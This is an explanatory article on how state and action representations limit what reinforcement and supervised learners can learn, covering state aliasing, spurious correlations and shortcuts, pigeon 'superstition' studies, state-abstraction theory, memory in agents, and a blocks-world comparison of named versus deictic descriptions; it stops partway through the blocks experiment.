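# How State and Action Representations Limit Learning, and How Spurious Correlations Become Rules

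## States, actions, features and misleading cues

In machine learning, a program learns a rule from examples or from trial and error, rather than having a person write it. Before learning starts, somebody has to decide what input the program will receive and what it will be able to do. These choices determine which rules it can learn. If the input leaves out a relevant difference between two situations, the program has to treat them alike. The program may also learn a rule based on an irrelevant detail in the input that happens to accompany success. Both problems occur in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, and in supervised learning, where it learns from labelled examples.

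### A cart in a corridor

Suppose a battery-powered cart is in a short corridor with a charging dock in the middle. Squares 1 and 2 are to the left of the dock, and squares 3 and 4 are to the right. At each step the cart moves one square left or right, but if it tries to move into an end wall, it stays where it is. The run ends when the cart reaches the dock.

The **state** is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is the square the cart is on. The **action space** is the set of actions the learner can choose from, here left and right. A **policy** is the learner's rule for choosing an action given what it observes. After each action the learner receives a **reward**, a number that here is 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for any other move. The **return** is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per step.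 With γ = 0.9, a cart on square 2 that moves right has a return of 1, and a cart on square 1, which needs two moves, has a return of 0.9. The best policy is to go right on squares 1 and 2 and left on squares 3 and 4. Its average return over the four starting squares is 0.95.

An **observation** is what the learner receives about the state, which may be only part of it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often assume, for simplicity, that the observation reveals the complete state. Suppose instead that the cart has no map, only a camera that reads the colour of the floor, which is red on square 1, grey on squares 2 and 3, and blue on square 4. A **representation** is a function, written Φ, that maps states to the description the learner uses, so here Φ(2) = Φ(3) = grey. A **feature** is one variable in a representation, chosen by a designer or learned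 from data. Floor colour is this cart's only feature. **State aliasing** occurs when two different states receive the same description, as squares 2 and 3 do here, so the learner must treat them alike.

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each description. With four distinguishable states and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. Merging squares 2 and 3 leaves only 2³ = 8, all of which take the same action on both grey squares. The best policy takes different actions on those squares, so it is no longer available. If the cart goes right on grey, it does well from the left half of the corridor, but from square 3 it moves to square 4, turns back to square 3, and repeats this loop forever. Its average return is at most 0.475, half of what was possible before the merge, and further training cannot raise it because training only selects among the eight remaining policies.

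A cart that tosses a fair coin on grey will eventually reach the dock. Its average return is about 0.80, which is better than 0.475 but still short of 0.95. A cart that remembers the last colour it saw can often tell the two grey squares apart, but it is then using a richer representation.

Merging states can be harmless. If squares 1 and 2 had shared a colour instead, eight policies would again have remained, but they would have included the best one, which goes right on both squares. A **Markov representation** meets a stricter standard, since it predicts rewards and its own next value as well as the full state does. Grey fails this test because moving right leads from one grey square to the dock and from the other to blue. Merging squares 1 and 2 fails it too, so a description can predict poorly and still allow the best policy.

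A gap in the action space has the same effect. Without "left", the sixteen policies shrink to one (1⁴ = 1), which never reaches the dock from squares 3 and 4. A limited action space can also put the dock out of reach without reducing the number of policies. If the motor can only move the cart two squares at a time, counting the dock as a square, and the cart stays where it is when a wall is in the way, there are still two actions and sixteen policies. But no policy can stop the cart at the dock if it starts from square 2. A double move to the right carries it over the dock to square 3, and a double move to the left from there carries it back. The *Reinforcement Learning Problem* chapter of Foundations of Computational Agents presents the standard setup, in which the agent has its possible states and its set of actions from the outset. Learning does not change them.

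### Two cues that agree

Irrelevant detail can cause trouble even when the representation leaves nothing out. Suppose the cart is now in front of the dock and must either enter or wait. It learns from 1,000 labelled examples, each with two binary cues and the right action. Cue A is whether the dock is free, and cue B is whether a ceiling lamp is on. Only cue A matters for the decision.

| Cue A: dock free | Cue B: lamp on | Right action | Examples, cues always agree | Examples, cues agree in 95% |
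|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | enter | 500 | 475 |
| no | no | wait | 500 | 475 |
| yes | no | enter | 0 | 25 |
| no | yes | wait | 0 | 25 |

When the cues always agree, the rules "follow cue A" and "follow cue B" both score 100%. So do "enter only if both cues are positive" and "enter if either is positive". The table's four rows allow sixteen rules, but the data determine the correct action only for the first two rows, which leaves these four rules with a perfect score. A million more examples of the same kind would leave them tied, because every example would fall in one of those two rows.

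The link between lamp and right action is a **spurious correlation**, a statistical link between a cue and success that holds in the training data, but not because the cue matters to the task. A learned rule that relies on such a link is a **shortcut**. *UNMASK* (2026), a work on text classifiers, distinguishes the two in its definitions. Many attributes in a data set may correlate with the label, and the trained model may exploit only some of them. A shortcut causes errors under **distribution shift**, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. If the lamp later goes on and off independently of the dock, the rule "follow cue B" is right half of the time, and if somebody rewires the lamp as an "occupied" sign, the rule is always wrong.

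The tied rules fit the training data equally well, so a learner must choose among them on some other basis. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples, a definition that *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) takes up. Every learner that generalizes beyond its examples has a bias in this sense, and the practical question is which cue it favours.

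Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested this with images of simple shapes. In their training sets, cues such as colour, shape, scale and orientation varied together, so each cue alone always gave the right label. They tested the trained networks on images in which the cues indicated different labels, to find out which cue each network was using. Three different kinds of network relied on colour, with accuracy near 100% when colour defined the right answer. For two of the three kinds, accuracy on the other cues fell to 33.3%, which is chance level with three classes. The ranking of cues changed little across random starting points.

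Networks will even ignore a cue that is nearly sufficient by itself. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), researchers joined an image of a handwritten digit to a small photograph, each predictive of the label. Every network they trained on these pairs used only the digit, although one of the same networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. Changing the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input, can alter this preference for simple features. In experiments with similar collages, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed only this function and shifted the networks' reliance towards the digit or the photograph, though with long enough training they returned to relying mainly on the simpler half.

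### When the cues agree in 95% of examples

With fifty exceptions, "follow cue A" still scores 1,000 out of 1,000, but "follow cue B" drops to 950 and the two mixed rules drop to 975. A learner that could read both cues equally well and trained until it made no errors would learn to follow cue A.

One of the two cues is usually easier to detect than the other. The lamp may be a bright patch in the camera image, whereas working out whether the dock is free may require recognising a parked cart from an awkward angle. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate predictivity, meaning how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They varied the two independently in artificial data. When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut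 feature was much more available, networks relied on it too heavily even though it was less predictive. This bias grew with the depth of the network, and linear models showed little of it.

One way to put numbers on this trade-off comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat learning as a search for the shortest total description of the labels:

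total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × (average bits per example to correct the rule's predictions),

where N is the number of training examples. Applied to the table, "follow cue A" needs no corrections. "Follow cue B" is wrong in 5% of cases, and correcting it costs −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits per example, or 286 bits over 1,000 examples. If reading cue A takes a rule that is 1,000 bits longer than the rule for the lamp, then the lamp is the cheaper choice until N reaches about 3,500. With agreement in 99% of examples the crossover moves to about 12,400, and with perfect agreement it never comes.

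Marty and colleagues tested predictions of this type on images of handwritten digits with a misleading colour. Across their configurations, the training-set size at which the theory predicts a change of cue had a correlation of 0.976 with the size at which networks actually changed. The networks changed gradually, whereas the idealised learner switches at a single point. More data is not always a remedy, because when a complicated but unreliable cue predicts the training labels better than the sound one does, a large enough training set leads the learner to adopt that cue despite its complexity.

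The compression account predicts which rule a model learns from a given amount of data, but not how training arrives at that rule. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof about the training process in a small case. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit alone predicts it. A third, irrelevant bit agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples. A network with one hidden layer, trained in small corrective steps by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), learns to use the third bit first, and does so exponentially fast.

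Each example influences the weights in proportion to how badly the network currently fits it. Once the third bit accounts for the great majority of examples, they contribute almost nothing more, so further learning depends on the exceptions, where the third bit disagrees with the label, and the useful feature hardly grows. If λ shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of input bits increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule if the third bit were absent.

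The theorem does not cover a constant share of exceptions, such as the 5% in the table. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the outcome then depends on the size of that share. In a run with 100 input bits and 10% exceptions, the useful feature remained suppressed. With a larger share, the network learned the true rule in a separate group of neurons but also kept the irrelevant feature.

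The timing of a misleading cue also seems to matter. In the image experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks exposed to a highly predictive texture early in training often failed later when texture and object conflicted. Making the texture less predictive at the start helped, but further training on data where the shortcut was common could quickly undo the benefit.

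An ordinary test may not reveal any of this. If the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, "follow cue B" scores 95% there too. Relying on a spurious cue can even raise the score on such data, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a class of regression models. This can happen when the sensor for cue A is noisy, because the lamp then provides some additional information about the dock for as long as the correlation lasts.

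### Observing a cue and setting it

The lamp and the state of the dock both predict the right action well, but changing one of them reveals the difference. In the 95% data, the lamp is on in 500 examples, and the dock is free in 475 of those. Suppose an engineer switches the lamp on or off by tossing a coin. The dock will then be free about half the time when the lamp is on, as it is overall.

Causal inference has a notation for this. An **intervention**, written do(X), sets a variable X from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. In the example,

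P(dock free | lamp on) = 0.95, but P(dock free | do(lamp on)) = 0.5.

A common explanation for the gap between the two numbers is a **confounder**, a variable that affects two others and makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. Perhaps a foreman arrives each morning, clears the dock and turns on the lamp. The foreman's arrival is then the confounder. When the engineer sets the lamp by coin flip instead, the foreman no longer controls it, and the correlation disappears.

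A learner that trains on recorded data only observes. A reinforcement learner can intervene through its actions, but only on what its action space reaches, so a cart that can only move left and right cannot try the light switch. An outside experimenter can intervene more freely. For example, Scimeca and colleagues intervened when they made images that set colour against shape, because they assigned the colours themselves instead of waiting for unusual combinations to occur.

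### Where misleading correlations come from

Spurious correlations have four common sources: the way people build the training set, the behaviour of a demonstrator, the learner's own behaviour, and chance.

People can build correlations into a training set by collecting examples under conditions that vary together, as with the foreman's mornings, or by choosing which examples to keep. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats confounding and selection as separate mechanisms. Selection changes how often particular values occur together without altering the individual examples. A clerk who deletes odd-looking records, such as those with the lamp on over an occupied dock, removes some of the few examples that could distinguish the two rules.

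A demonstrator is a person or program whose recorded behaviour the learner copies. If a human driver turns on the lamp after deciding to enter the dock, the lamp predicts the driver's choice almost perfectly in the recordings but is useless once the cart drives alone. The learner's own policy can also create misleading cues, because it influences which situations the learner meets. A cart that always approaches from the left will see the left-hand floor markings just before every reward, so its policy is the confounder that links the markings to the reward.

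Chance correlations are mostly a problem when there are few examples. An irrelevant cue that is positive half of the time has a 1 in 1,024 (1/2¹⁰) probability of agreeing with the relevant cue in all of ten examples. A representation with a thousand independent cues like this will therefore contain about one perfect match on average. With a thousand examples, the risk of a perfect match is practically zero. The risk is greatest for a learner that changes its behaviour after a handful of successes.

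In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner reduced pigeons to 75% of their well-fed weight and had a clock present food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct repeated movement. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that the food accidentally rewarded whatever the bird was doing when it arrived. The bird then tended to repeat that movement, which made the next delivery more likely to coincide with it, so the bird's own behaviour sustained a correlation that had begun by chance.

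Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure but observed the birds more closely, recording sixteen kinds of behaviour and when each occurred between feedings. Their results fit Skinner's explanation badly. Four birds received food regardless of their behaviour. In the early sessions, three of them mostly held their heads in the food opening, which was also the act that food most often followed. Accidental reward should have strengthened this behaviour, but the birds abruptly stopped it and began pecking the wall around the opening. One bird, which had not pecked in any earlier session, made the change between its seventh and eighth sessions. Since food naturally elicits pecking in pigeons, Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the birds were largely performing a feeding response in anticipation of food, though they conceded that this did not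 explain every case.

Skinner stood by his account in *Can the Experimental Analysis of Behavior Rescue Psychology?*, where he counted accidental reward among "the best evidence of the power of operant conditioning" (learning through consequences) and suggested that critics may have challenged it for that very reason. But later experiments also went against him. In the first experiment of *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) found that four birds behaved almost identically, circling away after food and then stepping and bobbing along the wall that held the hopper. Accidental reward should have produced different habits in different birds. None of the four pecked the wall, which also counts against a simple version of Staddon and Simmelhag's proposal. Timberlake and Lucas attributed the movements to the pigeon's ordinary repertoire for finding food. Ingvarsson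 and Fernandez (2022) reviewed later work in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* and concluded that the laboratory evidence does not appear to support accidental reward. Skinner's mechanism remains possible in principle, but the species' feeding tendencies seem to explain much more of these pigeons' behavior than coincidences of timing do.

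## Two states that look the same to the learner

The cart in the corridor lost half of its return when squares 2 and 3 shared a colour, but merging two states can do much more damage. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a problem with two states, two actions and a single observation, in which a learner that could have won at every step loses at almost every step.

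### Two states and one observation

The states are 1a and 1b, and the actions are A and B. In 1a, action B gives the learner a reward of R and moves it to 1b, while action A gives a reward of −R and leaves it in 1a. In 1b the actions swap roles, so A gives R and moves the learner to 1a, while B gives −R and leaves it in 1b.

A learner that sees the state chooses B in 1a and A in 1b, and earns R at every step. Its return is R + γR + γ²R + …, which equals R/(1−γ). With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is 10.

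If both states produce the same observation, a deterministic policy without memory has to be either "always A" or "always B". Starting from 1a, "always B" receives R once, moves to 1b, and then receives −R at every step. Its return is R − γR/(1−γ) = 1 − 9 = −8. Starting from 1b, it does worse because it never receives the positive reward.

| Policy | Return if the first action is right | Return if the first action is wrong |
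|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and acts on it | 10 | does not occur |
| Always A, or always B | −8 | −10 |
| Alternates A and B | 10 | 8 |

The gap between the two returns, here 10 and −8, is 2γR/(1−γ) in general, and it has no upper limit because R can be any size. Raising R is partly a change of units, since it multiplies both returns by the same factor. But the gap also widens when the learner gives more weight to the future. With γ = 0.99 and R still 1, the two returns are 100 and −98. Singh and colleagues concluded that there is no basis for hoping, in general, that performance will decline gently as observations become less complete.

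A coin flip does better than either deterministic policy. In both states it has an even chance of gaining or losing R, so its expected return is 0. When the learner sees the full state, some deterministic policy is always among the best, so a designer loses nothing by ruling out random ones. Here, ruling them out loses 8 points. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, ran a learning algorithm on this problem, starting from 10% A and 90% B, and it moved close to the even split. They also tried it on a job queue, where the learner saw the type of each arriving job but not how full the three servers were. The randomised policy placed 95% of jobs, against 87% for the best deterministic one.

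Alternating between A and B does better still. If the first action is wrong, the learner receives −R once and then R at every later step, so its return is −1 + 9 = 8. In this problem, action A always leaves the learner in 1a and action B always leaves it in 1b, whatever the starting state, so the learner can tell its current state from its last action. Remembering one action therefore recovers nearly everything the learner lost when the two states were merged.

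### A delayed reward behind an ambiguous observation

Many learners do not search among policies directly. They first estimate a value for each observation, meaning the return to expect from there on. TD(0), the simplest of the temporal-difference methods, revises this estimate after every step:

new V(x) = (1 − α)·V(x) + α·(r + γV(x′)),

where x is the current observation, x′ the next one, r the reward in between, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. TD(0) does not wait to see what happens after x′. It uses the stored estimate V(x′) in place of the rest of the future, which is sound only if x′ contains everything that matters about what comes next.

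In the second example of Singh and colleagues, observation X leads to a hidden state Za and observation Y leads to a hidden state Zb, both without reward. The learner observes both hidden states as Z. The next step gives a reward of 2 from Za and 0 from Zb. If the run then ends and the learner sees X and Y equally often, half of its visits to Z are followed by a reward of 2 and half by 0, so V(Z) settles at 1. With γ = 0.9, X and Y both receive a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, although their true values are 1.8 and 0. More runs do not separate the two estimates, because the update for X uses only V(Z), which averages over both routes.

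A Monte Carlo method waits until the run is over and averages the returns that followed each observation, which gives 1.8 for X and 0 for Y. TD(λ) is a family of methods between one-step learning and Monte Carlo. These methods blend predictions over different numbers of steps, and λ = 0 is one-step learning. In this example, TD(λ) gives X a value of 0.9(1 + λ) and Y a value of 0.9(1 − λ), or 1.35 and 0.45 when λ is one half. X gets the higher value for any λ above zero, but both values are correct only when λ = 1.

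Longer stretches of experience help because the learner credits the real reward to X directly, instead of through the average at Z. But a complete return includes the chance events of every later step, so it varies more from run to run. The learner also still can't tell Za from Zb. If the two states required different actions, a learner without memory would still have to treat them alike.

### Perceptual aliasing

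In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) had already described this problem in agents that choose where to direct their sensors. Such an agent may have the same internal description for different world states (state aliasing), or several descriptions for one world state, depending on where it is looking. Whitehead and Ballard used "perceptual aliasing" for both cases.

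Whitehead and Ballard's main example is a chain of seven states, s0 to s6, followed by a goal worth 5,000. The agent can move left or right, and γ is 0.8, so a state d steps from the goal is worth 5,000 × 0.8^(d−1). State s2 is worth 2,048 and state s5 is worth 4,000. If the agent cannot tell these two states apart, the best policy is still available, because moving right is best in both. But when Whitehead and Ballard started a learner on that policy and let it adapt, the learner moved away from the policy.

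The learner used Q-learning, which estimates an action value for each description and action. The action value is the return from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Basic Q-learning looks one step ahead, as TD(0) does. If m is the stored value of the merged description, the learner values s4 at 0.8m, because moving right from s4 leads to s5, which it sees as the merged description. From s3, moving right leads to s4 and appears to be worth 0.8 × 0.8m = 0.64m. Moving left leads to s2, which the learner also sees as the merged description, and appears to be worth 0.8m. Left therefore looks better, although it takes the agent further from the goal.

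Once the learner starts turning back at s3, it seldom reaches s5. The high returns that held m up become rare, so m falls and the learner starts moving right again. It then reaches s5 more often, and m recovers. Whitehead and Ballard found that the learner keeps switching policies in this way without settling. The one-step estimate is again part of the cause. A learner that followed the best policy apart from occasional detours, and averaged complete returns, would estimate 2,560 for right at s3 and about 1,638 for left, so it would keep going right.

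Whitehead and Ballard's remedy was to let the agent look around before acting. Before each physical action, it makes four perceptual moves, such as shifting its attention to another object, to collect several descriptions of the same world state. The algorithm credits the action's outcome to whichever description gave that action the highest value, which Whitehead and Ballard call the lion, after the lion's share. If the outcome falls short of the lion's estimate, the algorithm resets the estimate to zero. In a deterministic world, an ambiguous description will sooner or later overestimate the outcome, because its value averages over better and worse states, while an unambiguous one eventually stops overestimating. The agent thus learns where to look as well as what to do. In a task of uncovering a green block, it went from failing almost every trial to failing fewer than 5%.

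The method requires a deterministic world. With chance events, even good descriptions will sometimes overestimate the reward, and the algorithm will discard them. Every world state also needs at least one unambiguous description that the agent can obtain by looking around. This excludes tasks that require remembering the past, such as a bus driver having to remember until the next stop that the bell rang.

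### Which states can share a description

The chain shows that two states may not be safe to merge even if they have the same best action. Having the same value is not enough either, since 1a and 1b are both worth 10 to a learner that can tell them apart. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified the possible conditions for merging states in Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are decision problems with a fully visible state. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the results for five kinds of merge, given here from strictest to loosest.

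| What the merged states have in common | Planning with the merged states | Q-learning with the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rewards, and chances of reaching each merged state, for every action | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values, for every action | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
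| The best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | May not converge, but the actions it ranks highest are optimal |
| The best action only | Can give a worse policy | Can converge to a worse policy |

Q-learning is therefore fully reliable with a merge that preserves the optimal value of every action. If the merge preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates for the other actions may keep shifting, though Q-learning converges if the learner collects its experience with a fixed policy. The pair s2 and s5 falls in the last row. The fourth row corresponds to Whitehead and Ballard's standard for a good description, which is that all the states behind it have the same best action, with the same value.

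Walsh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a grid in which each state includes a position, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour or the counter never helps. The penalty for changing the counter is always 1, but the penalty for changing the colour grows with the colour's current value. A description that preserves every optimal action value therefore has to include the colour. Position is enough to preserve the best action and its value. The horizontal coordinate alone is enough to preserve the best action, but planning with only that coordinate produces a worse policy.

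A merge in the last row can still turn out well, though this isn't guaranteed. Squares 1 and 2 of the corridor have the same best action but different values. If they are merged, Q-learning would still learn to go right on them, since moving right sometimes reaches the dock at once and otherwise does no worse than moving left.

Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, gives a small example in which merging two states makes the worse action look better. The states are 0 and 1, and γ is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β gives 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. Action α gives the higher reward in both states. But if we merge the states and judge each action by its average reward when repeated, α gets only 1/6 per step, because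 it keeps the learner in state 0, while β gets 1/4. This comparison confuses the effect of the action with the effect of the state in which the learner takes it. If the learner tried both actions under the same mixture of states, α would have the higher average reward.

Hutter's main result is more encouraging, and it requires no assumptions about how the environment works. Suppose a representation merges histories (complete records of past observations, actions and rewards) only when their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. Then there is an ordinary MDP over the merged descriptions whose best policy, used in the real environment, loses at most 2ε/(1−γ)² in value, and nothing when ε = 0. This holds even if the merged descriptions are not Markov, whereas earlier work on merging had usually required them to be at least approximately Markov.

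Two states can lead to different next states and still have the same value. In an example with four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, the representation keeps only the last digit. State 10 always leads to 11, so the last digit changes from 0 to 1. From state 00, it stays 0 half of the time. The digit 0 is therefore a poor predictor of the next digit. But state 00 also gives a small immediate reward that exactly offsets its lower future rewards, and with γ = 0.9 both states are worth about 4.74. A learner that uses only the values can merge them safely. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) extends the approach to representations that merge actions as well as states.

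The difficulty is that nobody knows the optimal action values before solving the problem. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network may acquire a suitable representation as a by-product of learning action values from its history, provided it learns those values correctly. The paper also extends the table's ranking from states to histories. A representation that predicts rewards and the next representation preserves the optimal action values, but one that preserves those values need not make those predictions.

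Two situations rarely match exactly in practice, which is the reason Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) give for studying approximate merges in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. Hutter's bound also covers approximate merges, but it is loose. With γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 200ε. Hutter's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 10, and the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05.

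### Why a coarser description can do better

If merging is so risky, a designer might prefer to keep every detail. The argument against this is that details take data to learn about. François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, consider a learner that has a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot collect more. They split its expected shortfall from the best possible return into two parts:

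shortfall = lasting error + overfitting.

Asymptotic bias is the error that remains when the learner uses representation Φ with unlimited data. Overfitting is the additional error that arises with limited data because the learner mistakes chance patterns for real ones.

The number of policies is at most |A|^|Φ|, where |A| is the number of actions and |Φ| the number of descriptions. For the corridor cart with its three floor colours, this gives the eight policies counted earlier. If the description also includes the previous colour and the move in between, there are up to 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 descriptions and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 policies. One more step of history raises this to 108 descriptions and about 3 × 10³² policies. Many of these descriptions cannot occur in so short a corridor, but in a larger world most of them might. Five hundred recorded moves, spread evenly, would provide 83 examples for each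 pair of description and action with the current colour alone, 14 with one step of history and about two with two steps. With two examples per pair, a lucky outcome can easily make the wrong action look best.

François-Lavet and colleagues bound the lasting error using the **belief state**, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the learner has observed. They compare it with the probabilities given only the description. If the absolute differences, summed over the states, never exceed ε, the lasting error is at most 2εR_max/(1−γ)³, where R_max is the largest reward. Suppose a cart is on grey and its history shows that it is on square 2, while the colour alone leaves squares 2 and 3 equally likely. The probabilities are then (1, 0) and (½, ½), so ε is 1. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 2,000, in a problem where no return exceeds 1. The bound does go to zero as the probabilities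 given the description approach the belief state, but it is too loose to estimate how much error a particular merge will cause.

How coarse a state description should be depends on the amount of data. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends finer descriptions for large data sets and coarser ones for small data sets, even if the coarser ones lose relevant information by merging states that differ.

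### Memory as a remedy

When the present observation is ambiguous, designers usually add information from the past. The corridor cart, for example, could remember the last colour it saw. Most current systems learn a function, often a recurrent neural network, that updates a summary of the past with the latest observation and action at each step, rather than storing the whole record. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, instead use a window of earlier inputs.

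Williams and Singh's paper compares policies on a grid of eleven squares, where the learner senses only the walls to its east and west and whether it has reached the goal or a penalty square. The best deterministic policy without memory earned 0.024 per step, the randomised policy they learned earned 0.047, and an earlier algorithm with memory had reached 0.12. Randomising recovered some of the reward lost to aliasing, but considerably less than memory did.

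Memory cannot restore everything missing from a learner's current observation. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at squares of a grid to sink hidden ships. In the hardest version, the learner observes only whether its last shot hit. In an easier version, it sees a grid of all its previous hits and misses. In the easiest, it also sees the ships. A learner with good memory can turn the hardest version into the middle one, but it cannot in general match a player who sees the ships, because its observations never included their positions.

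An agent with memory can score higher for reasons other than recovering hidden state. Tao and colleagues tested simulated walking robots with part of the state hidden. In several tasks, recurrent agents that received only positions outperformed memoryless agents that received positions and velocities. Since the memoryless agents already had all the information, the advantage must have come from something else, such as the type of network. Changing the network's width also changed the scores. Tao and colleagues therefore propose testing memory on tasks where agents do better when given more of the state and other factors stay about the same, so that recovering the hidden state could improve the score.

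Language-model agents have long histories available as text, but they still have to work out the state from them. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests this by showing a model only part of an image of handwritten digits at a time. Such models easily recognise a digit in full view, so the difficulty is in assembling the partial views. Gemini-3.7-Flash identified 54% of single digits when it could not look back at earlier views and had to rely on written notes. It identified 57% with a map of coordinates instead of notes, although some other models did worse with the map. On sequences of several digits, no model in the August 2026 tests exceeded 30% with either kind of memory.

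Results on longer tasks are similar. *MemoryArena* (2026) gives agents tasks that span several sessions, where later steps depend on what happened earlier. Agents with current memory and retrieval systems completed few of them. Some failures occurred because the relevant fact was no longer in memory, but in others the agent had the fact and did not use it, which a larger memory would not fix. The paper attributes this partly to training, since nobody had trained these agents to consult a memory and revise their beliefs accordingly.

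How an agent stores its conclusions also matters. Many memory systems record one firm conclusion for each question, such as where an object is. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that this leads to self-reinforcing errors, because the agent acts on a mistaken entry as if it were certain. It instead keeps several candidate answers, each with a probability, to approximate the belief state. New evidence raises a candidate's probability by the noisy-OR rule, which multiplies the chances that each piece of evidence is wrong and subtracts the result from 1. Two independent observations that each support an answer with probability 0.6 give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. On one benchmark of long conversations and another of simulated household tasks, this method did better on average than well-known memory methods.

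## One blocks task described in three ways

Whitehead and Ballard's learner uncovered the green block using ways of looking and grasping designed for the task. A decade later, Finney, Gardiol and colleagues (2002) gave the task to learners with more general descriptions, to find out which description made learning easier. They reported the experiments in *Learning with Deictic Representation* and in a conference paper, *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (online since 2013). They expected learners to do better with a description that points at blocks than with one that names them, but the learners did worse.

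### Names and pointers

The simulated world is a table three blocks long, with a red block on top of a green one. A larger version adds a blue block that plays no part in the task. The agent earns 5 for picking up the green block, so it has to move the red one first. It loses 0.2 for an action that fails, such as grasping a covered block, and 0.1 for any other step.

In the named description, every block has an arbitrary name, including the three that form the table. The agent observes each block's colour and position, the name of the block underneath it, and whether the hand is full. It can pick up a block by name, put down the block it is holding, or move its hand left or right. The names change at random between trials, so the red block may be block 2 in one trial and block 4 in the next.

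A **deictic representation** identifies things by their relation to the agent, as in "the block I am looking at". Here the agent has a pointer, called the focus, and a marker that it can leave on a block and return to later. It can move the focus one block in any direction or send it to a block of a chosen colour. "Pick up" applies to the block in focus, so the agent doesn't have to name a block. Finney and colleagues tried two versions. In "focused" deixis, the agent observes the colour of the block in focus, whether that block is in its hand, and whether the marker is on a neighbouring block. "Wide" deixis adds similar information about the marked block.

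| | Named blocks | Pointer descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying states, smaller world | 5,760 | 1,200 |
| Underlying states, larger world | 172,800 | 8,640 |
| Possible observations, smaller world | about 10 billion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Possible observations, larger world | about 3 trillion | 512 (focused) or 4,096 (wide) |
| Actions, smaller and larger world | 5 and 6 | 12 and 12 |

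The coloured blocks in the smaller world have 12 possible arrangements. The named description has 12 × 120 × 4 = 5,760 states, because five blocks can be named in 5! = 120 ways and two yes-or-no facts (whether the hand is full and whether the agent is active) have 4 combinations. The pointer description has no names, but the focus and the marker can each be on any of the five blocks, which gives 12 × 5² × 4 = 1,200 states. The observation counts for named blocks include many combinations that cannot occur. With the five actions, the only blocks the agent can pick up are the red and the green. An appendix to the technical report counts eight actions, apparently because it includes attempts to pick up the table.

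### Why the pointers should have won

An agent that has learned to pick up block 2 when block 2 is green and uncovered has learned nothing about block 4. It must learn a separate version of the rule for each block's name, while a pointer agent learns the rule only once. Adding blocks also doesn't change the pointer agent's observations and actions, and its attention stays on the part of the world where it can act.

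Finney and colleagues knew that different states look alike to an agent that sees only one block at a time. If the agent is focused on a red block and its hand is empty, the red block may still be covering the green one, or the agent may have already moved it to the table. They therefore added recent observations and actions to the input. An agent that has just moved its focus up from the green block to the red one can infer that the red block is on top.

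The agent estimated action values with a small neural network for each action and took a random action 10% of the time. After every 200 training steps, learning paused for a 100-step test, during which the agent still took some random actions. Because the descriptions require different numbers of steps, Finney and colleagues scaled the scores so that the best possible score for each was 1.

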